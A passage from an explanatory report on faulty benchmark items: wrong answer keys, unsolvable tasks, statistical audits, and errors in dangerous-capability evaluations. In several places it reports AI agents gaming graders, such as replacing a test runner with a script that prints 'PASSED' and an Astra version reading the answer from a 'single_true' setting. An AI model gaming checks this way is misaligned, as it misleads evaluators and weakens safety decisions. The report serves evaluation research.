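The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer changed. For most models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on those items, which implies that these items made up about a quarter of the benchmark. Many of the 1,143 revisions must therefore have corrected only the reference solution, which doesn't affect scores.

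The gains may also be somewhat overstated. The team used the models' answers to help decide which items to recheck, and models suggested some of the corrections. If the team was more likely to notice a wrong key when the models disagreed with it, correcting those keys would tend to raise scores, while errors that favored the models would remain. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

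The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. Most of the original gaps between models were several points wide, and the corrections raised every model's score by a similar amount. Errors can distort a ranking more near the top of the scale, where the gaps are small.

Defective questions can change how models rank, as they did on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Vendrow and colleagues revised the set by giving its questions to several models and checking by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One bad question began with ten stalls of cows and then divided some new cows among "the twenty stalls". Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. They put the share of invalid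 questions at about 5%, but the revision labels 88 of the 997 questions in their sample as invalid, which is nearly 9%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a strong model score below a weaker one. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions. A strong model solves 940 of the 950 sound questions but matches only 5 of the wrong answers, so it scores 94.5%. A weaker model solves 920 of the sound questions and matches 30 of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw them in training, so it scores 95%. With the faulty questions removed, the strong model scores 98.9% and the weaker model 96.8%.

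Checking only the questions that some model gets wrong will miss errors in the answer key when every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Truong and colleagues instead look for faulty questions using statistical patterns in many models' answers.

### Tasks that no model passes

Benchmark designers want some tasks that current models can't do, so that the benchmark stays useful as models improve. But a broken task has the same 0% pass rate as a very hard one.

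Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to tell them apart. They studied records from the making of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, mostly by typing commands. Of 639 tasks with recorded scores, 125 were never passed by any agent during an ordinary attempt.

The researchers sorted these 125 tasks with a series of checks:

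1. In 14 tasks, the author's own solution failed.
2. In 8, technical failures such as an unreachable environment caused at least half of the failed attempts.
3. In 4, agents told to pass by any means had found a way to trick the grader, but nobody had passed honestly.
4. In 78, the author's solution had passed every time the researchers had a record of it.
5. For the other 21, there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the task could be solved.

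At least 26 of the 125 tasks had a known fault, and only 78 had good evidence of being solvable. A leaderboard would show 0% for two tasks that agents failed in different ways. In iron-codex, one of the 78, agents had failed 33 times, often after long attempts. In the other, which the checks excluded, all 18 attempts had ended in technical failures before the agent did any real work.

Even the 78 may include some broken tasks. For 53 of them, only one run of the author's solution was recorded, so an unreliable grader could have passed it by luck. More seriously, these checks can't detect overly narrow tests. The pylint item would pass them because the original fix does contain a function called `get_annotation`. To catch such tests, someone has to write a different correct solution and see whether the grader accepts it.

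The records also cover 555 proposed tasks that were left out of the benchmark. Agents' average pass rate was 17% on tasks that reviewers had rejected as ambiguous and 18% on tasks rejected as broken or unreliable. If a benchmark's designers selected tasks only for their low pass rates, they would keep many of these defective tasks.

### Which faults do forecasting questions share?

All seven question faults have counterparts in these audits:

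| Fault in a forecasting question | Example from a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two reasonable readings | The scikit-learn report doesn't say whether the library should obey the "copy" setting or drop it |
| An outcome the criteria don't cover | A correct pylint fix that has no function called `get_annotation` |
| A false assumption | A chemistry question with impossible molecular masses |
| A missing or changed source | A SWE-Bench Pro test that needs a program nobody installed |
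| Facts that stay unclear | The 689 uncertain items in Humanity's Last Exam |
| Only one realistic result | Terminal-Bench tasks in which even the author's solution fails |
| Clear criteria that miss the point | NodeBB tests that supply an email address when the task is to register without one |

Some benchmark faults have no real counterpart in forecasting. For example, the sympy tests enforce requirements that the model cannot see. Forecasters can read the resolution criteria before they commit, though the criteria may be vague. If they spot a gap, they can ask about it or skip the question, while a model that skips an item usually fails it.

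Answer keys that were wrong from the start are also a problem specific to evaluations. Thousands of forecasters can check a tournament's resolution against the news, but an error in a benchmark's answer key can go unnoticed for years, especially if the benchmark's owners keep the answers private to stop models from learning them.

The other major difference is that a model can copy a benchmark answer, for example by memorizing a published bug fix or downloading it. Nobody can look up the result of an election that hasn't happened, so forecasting has this problem only when researchers test models on past events.

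Tampering with the grader has a loose counterpart in prediction markets. Dan and colleagues showed that, under SWE-Bench Pro's original setup, a program could fix nothing and still get full marks by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED". The traders who paid Soulja Boy to delete his tweets also changed what the resolver would measure. Dan and colleagues prevented the benchmark tampering by moving each solution to a clean copy of the environment before grading it. A prediction market can't do this because it resolves on real-world events.

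## Finding defective items from patterns in the answers

Experts can spend hours checking a single benchmark item, so it helps to know which ones to check first. Exam designers have long identified suspect questions by looking at who got each one right. Strong students get a sound question right more often than weak ones, so if the best students fail a question that the worst students pass, its answer key may be wrong. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied this idea to AI systems.

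### Five models, four items

The simplest version uses the item-total correlation, which measures whether the models that pass an item also tend to have high total scores. Let X be 1 if a model passes the item and 0 if it fails, and let S be the model's total score. Then

item-total correlation = covariance of X and S / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of S).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a sound item should have a positive value.

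Suppose five models each answer four items. Item 4 is the noble-gas question from Humanity's Last Exam. Models A, B and C correctly answer radon but get no credit, while D and E give the answer in the key, oganesson.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 (wrong key) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
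| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −0.76 | |
| Correlation with the other three items | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.91 | |

Models that passed item 4 have an average total of 1.5, and those that failed it average 2.67, so passing the item correlates negatively with the total. The last row leaves each item out of the total it is compared with, because otherwise the item would be partly correlated with itself. This matters in a short test, where each item makes up a large part of the total.

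With the right key, the totals would be 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The wrong key halved the gap between A and E and gave D the same total as C. It also lowered the correlations in the last row for the three sound items, because their comparison totals include item 4.

Five models are far too few to rely on, because if two of them had passed item 4 by luck, there would be a 1 in 10 chance that they were the two weakest.

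### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is two units higher, and 12% of the time when it is two units lower. The chance of passing rises with ability for every item, so an item that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones doesn't fit this pattern.

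Truong and colleagues show that benchmark developers implicitly accept the Rasch model when they treat a total score as a full summary of ability. On that view, if two AI models each pass 70 of 100 items, it doesn't matter which 70 they passed. The Rasch formula follows from this view and the assumption that an AI model's results on different items are independent given its ability. It also follows that no two items should be negatively correlated, and that every item should correlate positively with the total score.

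Their three warning signals check for violations:

- **Average tetrachoric correlation** treats each pass or fail as a cutoff on a hidden, continuous scale, and estimates how closely an item's scale tracks those of the other items.
- **Item scalability** adds up an item's covariances with the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- **Item-total correlation** is the measure in the table.

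On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all three methods found known bad questions faster than simpler ones did, though each missed some that another caught.

### What the experts confirmed

Truong and colleagues then applied the tetrachoric signal to nine benchmarks, four of which were parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Between 40 and 91 models had answered each benchmark. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items in each. For example, two medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked a Thai exam.

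The reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) on one benchmark, the highest precision among the nine. Stanford University (2025), however, reported 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

The flaws varied. On a GSM8K question about the cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In the Thai exam, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. A safety benchmark included a prompt for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", with "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

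The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws the reviewers would have found in 50 ordinary items. On GSM8K, they might have found many. When Truong and colleagues had people inspect its first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. Benchmark size also matters. Fifty items are 20% of the smallest benchmark, which has 252, but less than 1% of the largest, which has 5,693, so the reviewers of the smallest had to go proportionally much further down the list of suspected items.

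### An audit with 114 models

A larger audit did compare flagged items with the rest. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests of math and science. In the other four, the model picks the best of two or more replies to a user, and the answer key records which one is supposed to be best.

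Land and Bikel used a method from item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model. Its curve is more flexible than the Rasch model's, with an adjustable floor, for lucky guesses, and an adjustable ceiling. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once assuming that very strong models almost always match the key and once assuming that they almost never do. They flagged the item if the second version fitted the answers better.

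The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. If the 3% rate applies to the roughly 18,300 other items in the analysis, the method missed about 550 faulty items and correctly flagged about 710.

The percentages also depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. It read arguments from strong models for and against each key and decided which side was right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out barely changed which items looked suspicious. The greater risk is that strong models share a mistake, because they would then all reject a correct key and GPT-5.4 might well agree with them. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was often right but sometimes defended the key too readily when both replies were acceptable.

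A much simpler method, which a benchmark developer could run in a spreadsheet, did nearly as well. Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, and 78.6% of the 874 top-ranked items were faulty.

Many of the errors came from the rules used to build the benchmarks. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, the method flagged 32% of the items it analyzed. That section pairs a very short version of the better reply with a long, formatted version of the worse one, to test whether models prefer style to substance. Some replies became too short to be useful. In one item, which asks for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, the "better" reply just restates the request, while the "worse" one contains a working program.

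Wrong keys can also help identify models that have seen the answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys in the reply-choosing benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model may have learned from data that overlapped with the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel couldn't check because its developer hasn't released its training data.

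### When the patterns mislead

A sound item can look bad if a benchmark measures several abilities. Suppose a test has 90 math questions and 10 on Thai grammar. One model answers 80 math questions and 2 Thai ones correctly, totaling 82. Another answers 50 and 9 correctly, totaling 59. If most models follow this pattern, the Thai questions will correlate negatively with the total even though nothing is wrong with them. Calculating the correlations separately for each subject would avoid this, if someone knows what the subjects are. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) identified three abilities behind models' results, so real differences can be lost in a single total.

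Suspicious items are also more likely to have wrong keys when more models have taken the test. With all 114 models, 98% of Land and Bikel's 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, leaving aside items with no single best answer. With 29 models the figure was 90%, and with seven it was 71%. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks rarely have results from more than 100 models, and many of those models share training data and make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, though two of their nine benchmarks had only 40 and 41 models.

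Strong models can also fail a sound item because they know enough to find a wrong answer convincing. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has wrong options designed to look right. On some questions, weak models guess roughly at random while strong ones choose the same wrong answer, which is the pattern a wrong key would produce. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions. They counted all six as false alarms because experts had validated the questions, but didn't have specialists recheck them, so a few of the keys could still be wrong.

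If every model fails an item, the item-total correlation can't be calculated, because the scores on that item don't vary. Land and Bikel set aside and read 27 items on which all the general-purpose models disagreed with the key. They judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five had no clear best answer. Four of the 27 had reference solutions in which the same fraction was miscopied.

None of those 27 items was simply hard, whereas most of the tasks that no model passed in the Terminal-Bench records seemed solvable. This is probably because today's models seldom all fail a sound school math problem but can easily all fail a long computing task. A benchmark developer should therefore have someone read every item that no model passes, without assuming beforehand that it is defective or just hard.

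### Checking the wording instead

Answer patterns are available only after many models have taken the test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the text of multiple-choice questions. Language models apply 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. For example, a question should have one correct answer and plausible wrong ones, avoid vague words such as "mostly", and list numerical options in order.

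Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. By that standard, the tool rejected over 90% of questions in seven of the benchmarks. Questions from student exams did much better than those written by crowdworkers or software.

Such high rates reflect the rules as much as the questions. The rules count flaws such as numbers in the wrong order, which don't make the correct answer wrong. The checkers also aren't very accurate. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on benchmark questions 82% of the time, while labeling every question fine would have matched them 74% of the time. On questions from student exams, where flaws were rarer, the model agreed 86% of the time, which is worse than the 93% it would have reached by labeling every question fine.

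Still, wording seems to affect results. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 84% on the rest, although the badly worded questions may also have been harder. When Balepur and colleagues removed the badly worded questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved no model by more than one place on average.

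Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, and the share of questions that appeared to have more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the correct answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", but an added option, marked wrong, says that it "does not change".

Rules about wording and patterns in the answers catch different problems. One MMLU question asks what a parsimonious model is, and the answer key wrongly defines it as one that "includes too many variables". Rules about wording are unlikely to catch this error because the question is well written, but strong models will keep being marked wrong on it, and that pattern can reveal the error. Rules about wording can catch a vague question before any model has answered it.

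### Would this work on forecasting questions?

*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, extends item response theory from right-or-wrong answers to probabilities. It applies this to a geopolitical tournament to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* uses item response theory to re-examine whether teamwork and training improve forecasts. Both studies concern forecasters' skill and the difficulty of questions, and nobody seems to have tested whether the method can find ambiguous questions.

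Looking for questions on which poor forecasters beat good ones would probably be an unreliable way to find defective forecasting questions, because this often happens on sound questions too. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%. A good forecaster says 20% and a poor one says 50%. If the event happens, the good forecaster's Brier score is 0.64 and the poor one's is 0.25, where lower is better. Over a thousand sound questions like this, the poor forecaster would score better on about 200, and each of those would look like a benchmark item with a wrong answer key.

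Signals from before the resolution avoid this problem. One possible signal is a set of forecasts with two peaks, although a clear question can produce the same pattern. On the question about robotaxis in Oslo, forecasters who thought a service with safety drivers would count entered 80%, and those who thought it wouldn't entered 10%. If the question were instead whether the city council will approve robotaxis this year, half the forecasters might enter 80% because they think the mayor has the votes, and half might enter 10% because they think the mayor lacks them.

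A platform can tell the two cases apart by asking for a separate forecast under each reading of the question. If it asks the robotaxi forecasters this way, they all say 80% if safety drivers count and 10% if they don't, and the disagreement disappears. The council forecasters would still disagree, because they differ on how the council will vote, not on what "approve" means.

Disagreement that persists after the facts are known is also strong evidence of ambiguity. The council forecasters will agree as soon as the council votes. But if a robotaxi service opens with safety drivers, one group will go to nearly 100% while the other stays low. Similarly, users proposed both Yes and No after everyone had seen what Zelenskyy wore. Once the facts are known, however, any fix to the question will hurt someone.

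Looking for two peaks will also miss many ambiguous questions. Gil points out that questions usually become ambiguous only in unlikely cases that nobody had considered. Forecasters who never thought of a partial mobilization in Russia couldn't have disagreed about whether it would count. Forecasters who copy the crowd's average can also hide the peaks by filling in the gap between them, so a platform would do better to look at forecasts people made before seeing the crowd's. Prediction markets can't easily use this signal, because a price of 45 cents could come from general agreement or from two opposed camps.

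Requests for clarification are more direct evidence, since the person asking has noticed a problem. The platform would have to adjust for a question's popularity, because questions with more forecasters will draw more requests. Some of the confusion may come from the headline rather than the criteria. A commenter on the blog post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that the more precise the criteria become, the more likely they are to differ from the headline. Forecasters who read only the headline would then be answering a different question, and adding detail to the criteria wouldn't help them.

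The available evidence is indirect. Kota's and FutureSearch's results suggest that disagreement between models signals that a question is hard to resolve, but those models judged outcomes after the event. Wen and colleagues' models, which saw only the rules and dates, could barely predict disputes.

Metaculus could run a first test with data it already has, by checking whether bots' forecasts in its early 2026 tournament were more spread out, or more often clustered around two values, on the questions it annulled than on the others. It would need to compare questions with similar average forecasts, since forecasts near 50% have more room to differ than forecasts near 1%.

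### Flags are for review

Even a useful signal would flag many sound questions. Suppose 80 of 1,000 forecasting questions are ill-posed, and the signal catches half of them while also flagging 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 ill-posed questions and 92 sound ones. A moderator could then review 132 questions instead of 1,000, but annulling all 132 would be a mistake because most of them are sound.

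For benchmarks, Land and Bikel describe their flags as "a review queue and not a relabeling". Automatic deletion would also favor the models that already lead, because the method selects items that strong models fail. Suppose model A passes 900 of 1,000 items and model B passes 880, and the method flags 40 items that B passes and A fails. Deleting all 40 gives A 93.8% and B 87.5%, so A's lead grows from 2 points to 6.3. If reviewers find that only 20 are defective and delete those, the lead is 4.1 points. The other 20 show real weaknesses in model A that anyone choosing between the models would want to know about.

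Reviewers should see a mix of flagged and unflagged items without being told which is which. Knowing that an item was flagged may lead them to look for faults because they expect to find them, and reviewing only flagged items wouldn't show how many faults the method missed. Many confirmed faults can be fixed without deleting the item. The popsicle question, for example, is fine once the grader accepts "$7.00".

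## Item errors in dangerous-capability evaluations

A broken item in a coding benchmark may lead a business to choose the wrong coding assistant. Dangerous-capability evaluations can have broken items too, but their results help a company decide how tightly to restrict a model or whether to release it.

### From a score to a safeguard

OpenAI's rules for severe risks define two levels of concern, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Trying this out directly would be dangerous, so OpenAI tests related skills. For the High level, it uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compares the model's scores with "indicative thresholds" taken from human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety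 report for a model released in September, gives these results:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

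If refusals count as correct, Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High and applied the safeguards for that level, including software that monitors conversations and blocks high-risk answers.

In cybersecurity, the decision depended more on expert judgment. OpenAI combined benchmark scores with trials that its own specialists supervised, and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This meant restrictions even inside the company, such as encrypting copies of the model and monitoring everything it did with tools.

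Test results can also affect safeguards when a model is below a threshold. OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stronger safeguards and a phased release even though it hadn't reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, partly because benchmarks can't cover every way of using a model. Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 by comparing its cybersecurity skills with those of other Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) used a set of evaluations to reach an overall judgment that catastrophic risks remained low.

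### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. It uses a test that gives a high score to 95% of models with the ability and 5% of models without it. If the model gets a low score, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2%.

Now suppose the test has faulty items that reject correct answers, so it misses 30% of capable models instead of 5%. A model that scores low then has about a 12% chance of being dangerous. If the company considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless restriction, it should restrict a model if its chance of being dangerous is above 10%. The low score no longer justifies a release, but a company that doesn't know about the faulty items will release the model anyway.

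Items that accept wrong answers can give harmless models high scores. If this happens to 30% of harmless models, the chance that a high-scoring model is dangerous falls from 89% to 58%. The company should still restrict the model, but about four in ten of its alarms will be false, and biologists and security staff will needlessly lose useful help. After a few false alarms, the company may also start to ignore high scores or raise the threshold, and could then miss a dangerous model.

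How much these items matter depends on the threshold. If a share f of the items always fail, a share g always pass, and the threshold is T, a model reaches the threshold when it solves this share of the sound items:

(T − g) / (1 − f − g).

The tacit knowledge test has a threshold of 80%. If 10% of its items always fail, a model must pass 89% of the remaining items to reach the threshold, and if more than 20% always fail, no model can reach it. On the virology test, which has a threshold of 31%, the same 10% raises the requirement only to 34%. Items that always pass matter more when the threshold is low. If 10% of items always pass, the share of the remaining items that a model must pass falls from 80% to 78% on the tacit knowledge test, but from 31% to 23% on the virology test.

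Basing the threshold on experts' scores on the same questions partly protects against item errors, because a wrong answer key lowers the experts' scores too. It doesn't help if the fault affects only the model, such as a time limit that cuts off its answer.

### Faulty tasks and faulty grading

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways a test of AI agents can go wrong. A test has task validity if an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader records a pass exactly when the agent completed the task. The researchers turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten, including the security benchmark Cybench, had gaps in how they reported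 results.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. The grader gave credit for one type of attack whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the database had never run it. This fault in outcome validity inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. There was also a fault in task validity. Contact with a particular server was supposed to show that an agent had manipulated the web application, but agents could contact the server directly from inside the test network. The researchers became suspicious because agents kept passing that part of the test. Fixing the fault lowered success rates by another 10%.

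Both faults made agents look more dangerous than they were. Errors in OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, had the opposite effect. Of its 46 web-browser tasks, 13 had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

Testing an agent that does nothing can help reveal faulty grading. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such an agent scored 38%, higher than an agent running GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the grader gave credit as long as the agent left the booking records unchanged.

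### Which flaw did the model find?

CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known security flaws in open-source software. In the standard setting, the agent gets a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must create an input that crashes the program. The grader tries the input on the original program and on a later version in which the developers fixed the flaw. The agent passes if only the original crashes.

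This check is easy to run, but a crash doesn't show which flaw caused it. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (November 2026), Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks. They treated the crash report stored with each task as the record of the intended flaw, and checked whether the description, the developers' fix and the two program versions matched it. A language model judged each task twice. Its judgments agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts decided the other 107.

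The audit labeled 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of them, the "fixed" version still contained a flaw that fit the description, so an agent could do what the description asked and still fail because both versions crashed. In 110 tasks, the description and the fix were both about a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In the remaining 23, either the description or the recorded fix was wrong, but not both.

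Ding and Wu also ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, once on every task. They then used crash reports and a language model to work out which flaw each of its final submissions had triggered.

| Result | Intended flaw | Another flaw | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Failed because both versions crashed | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| Failed without crashing the original program | | | | 72 |

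GLM-5.3's official score was 85.3%. Counting only passes that triggered the intended flaw lowers it to 78.8%. Another 20 submissions triggered the intended flaw but failed because the later version also crashed, perhaps for a different reason. Counting these as passes too raises the score to 80.1%.

An inconsistent task can still produce a correct score. GLM-5.3 passed 178 of the 338 inconsistent tasks by triggering the intended flaw. On tasks without a known inconsistency, 39 of its 1,052 passes were for triggering a flaw other than the intended one.

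The lower scores aren't obviously better for assessing danger. The 89 passes for other flaws are errors if the aim is to test whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw. But if the aim is to test whether it can crash software by exploiting any flaw, they are real successes, as are most of the 149 cases in which both versions crashed, and GLM-5.3 succeeded on about 94% of tasks. Correcting the official score to 78.8% would make the model look less capable because it found a different flaw from the one specified, a difference that may matter little to someone worried about attacks.

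The audit has several limits. Reviewers who didn't know the original labels rechecked 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks and overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as inconsistent. They found no missed faults among the 40 tasks they checked from the group with no known inconsistency, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 7.5% in that group. No one independently checked the judgments about which flaw GLM-5.3 had triggered, and the score changes come from one run of one model.

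### Wrong keys and wrong settings

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues examined eight benchmarks of security knowledge and analysis, which together contain 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with access to search results examined 998 of these. It confirmed label errors in 238 (23.8%) and found 653 false alarms, while the other 107 fell into neither group.

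The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, not the benchmarks' overall error rate. The 238 confirmed errors are only 0.5% of all the questions, but the unflagged questions may contain more. Land and Bikel got a far higher precision, roughly 79%, from a similar method using their ten strongest models. Two differences may explain part of the gap: Berriche and colleagues' ten models included some small ones, and security facts change as new flaws are discovered.

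Faulty settings changed scores much more than wrong answer keys could have. One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text). The service that ran GPT-5.4 didn't accept limits below 16, so every request failed. The grader then searched the error messages for answer letters, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Settings can also inflate a score. On a task from another benchmark, the grader excluded any answer it couldn't parse. It could parse only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. With consistent settings across benchmarks, it scored 70.9%.

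Most people would check the settings if a model scored 0.3%, but a fault that lowered its score by 20 points would be harder to notice and could put a dangerous model below a threshold.

Even with the right settings, these benchmarks reveal little about specialized security skills. A single factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks, so the tasks mostly separated models by overall strength.

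### Repairs to METR's tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of the tasks behind these estimates. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53, redefining 40 of them. It generally made these changes because a description was confusing, a model could easily get credit through a trick, or the scoring contained errors. METR therefore removed or redefined 55 tasks, or 32%. This is only a rough guide to how many were defective, because some changes may have been minor.

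GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes after the revision, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. But METR also added 73 tasks and switched testing software, so the new estimates don't show how much the repairs mattered. Most of them were within the old margins of error.

Time horizons can also be wrong even when every task is graded correctly, because METR calculates them partly from how long each task takes a person. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If it overestimated those times, models that passed the tasks would seem able to work alone for longer than they can.

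Broken tasks especially distort estimates of high reliability. METR (2026) explains that if broken tasks keep every model from scoring above 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon will be zero for all models, however capable. Avoiding this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Small choices in the analysis also matter more once models pass most tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

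### Biology and chemistry tests

No one seems to have published a count of defective items in any biology or chemistry test that companies use to assess dangerous capabilities. FutureHouse's estimate that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam are defective may not apply to these tests, because contributors wrote that exam for a different purpose.

The makers of the biology tests check their questions. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in OpenAI's virology test, and independent experts reviewed TroubleshootingBench. These reviews should remove many errors but may not catch them all. OpenAI found serious faults in dozens of items in SWE-bench Verified, even though three software developers had checked each one.

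The format of the virology test makes it especially vulnerable to errors in its answer key. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If the key is wrong for 2% of statements, a question with four statements has about an 8% chance of containing at least one error, and a question with ten has about an 18% chance. A model that judged every statement correctly would be marked wrong on every question that contains an error.

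OpenAI based its 80% threshold for the tacit knowledge test on the experts' most common answer to each question. That answer appears to have differed from the answer key on 12 of the 60 questions. The experts may have been wrong, since the questions are meant to be obscure, but some of the key's answers could be wrong instead.

With so few questions, a handful of errors can decide the result. A model that answers 85% of sound questions correctly should pass the 80% threshold, but if four of the 60 answer keys are wrong and the model never matches them, its expected score is 79%. Chance also matters, since the standard error of a score near 80% on 60 questions is about 5 points.

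Scores that seem to come from the same test may be based on different questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 107 from a newer version, which has 279 questions including those with images. The Beam report also describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish, a limitation that even a perfect answer key wouldn't remove.

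Outsiders can't audit many of these tests because the questions are secret. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific have never published the tacit knowledge questions, and people who took part in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) agreed not to share the questions they saw. There are good reasons for secrecy, since published questions can end up in training data and some could help people do harm. But Ding and Wu could check CyberGym only because its materials were available.

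Even outside evaluators may not be free to report everything they find. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post about it.

### Faults that companies have reported

Some companies do describe faults in their own tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers several, and they affected scores in both directions.

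OpenAI retired a test that asked models which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the models weren't supposed to know that. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. The final version scored 0.0%, below the 30% threshold. Choosing one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time, so the zero may reflect how Astra answered, such as naming several proteins or none, and not just what it knew about proteins.

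Another retired test required models to design DNA sequences and graded the sequences using a different AI model's predictions. A model could get a high score by learning the grading model's mistakes, without designing sequences that would work in a laboratory. OpenAI also stopped using a set of research questions because some weren't solvable under the test conditions.

OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark, couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, and that this limited how high scores could go. OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate the cause of each crash and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

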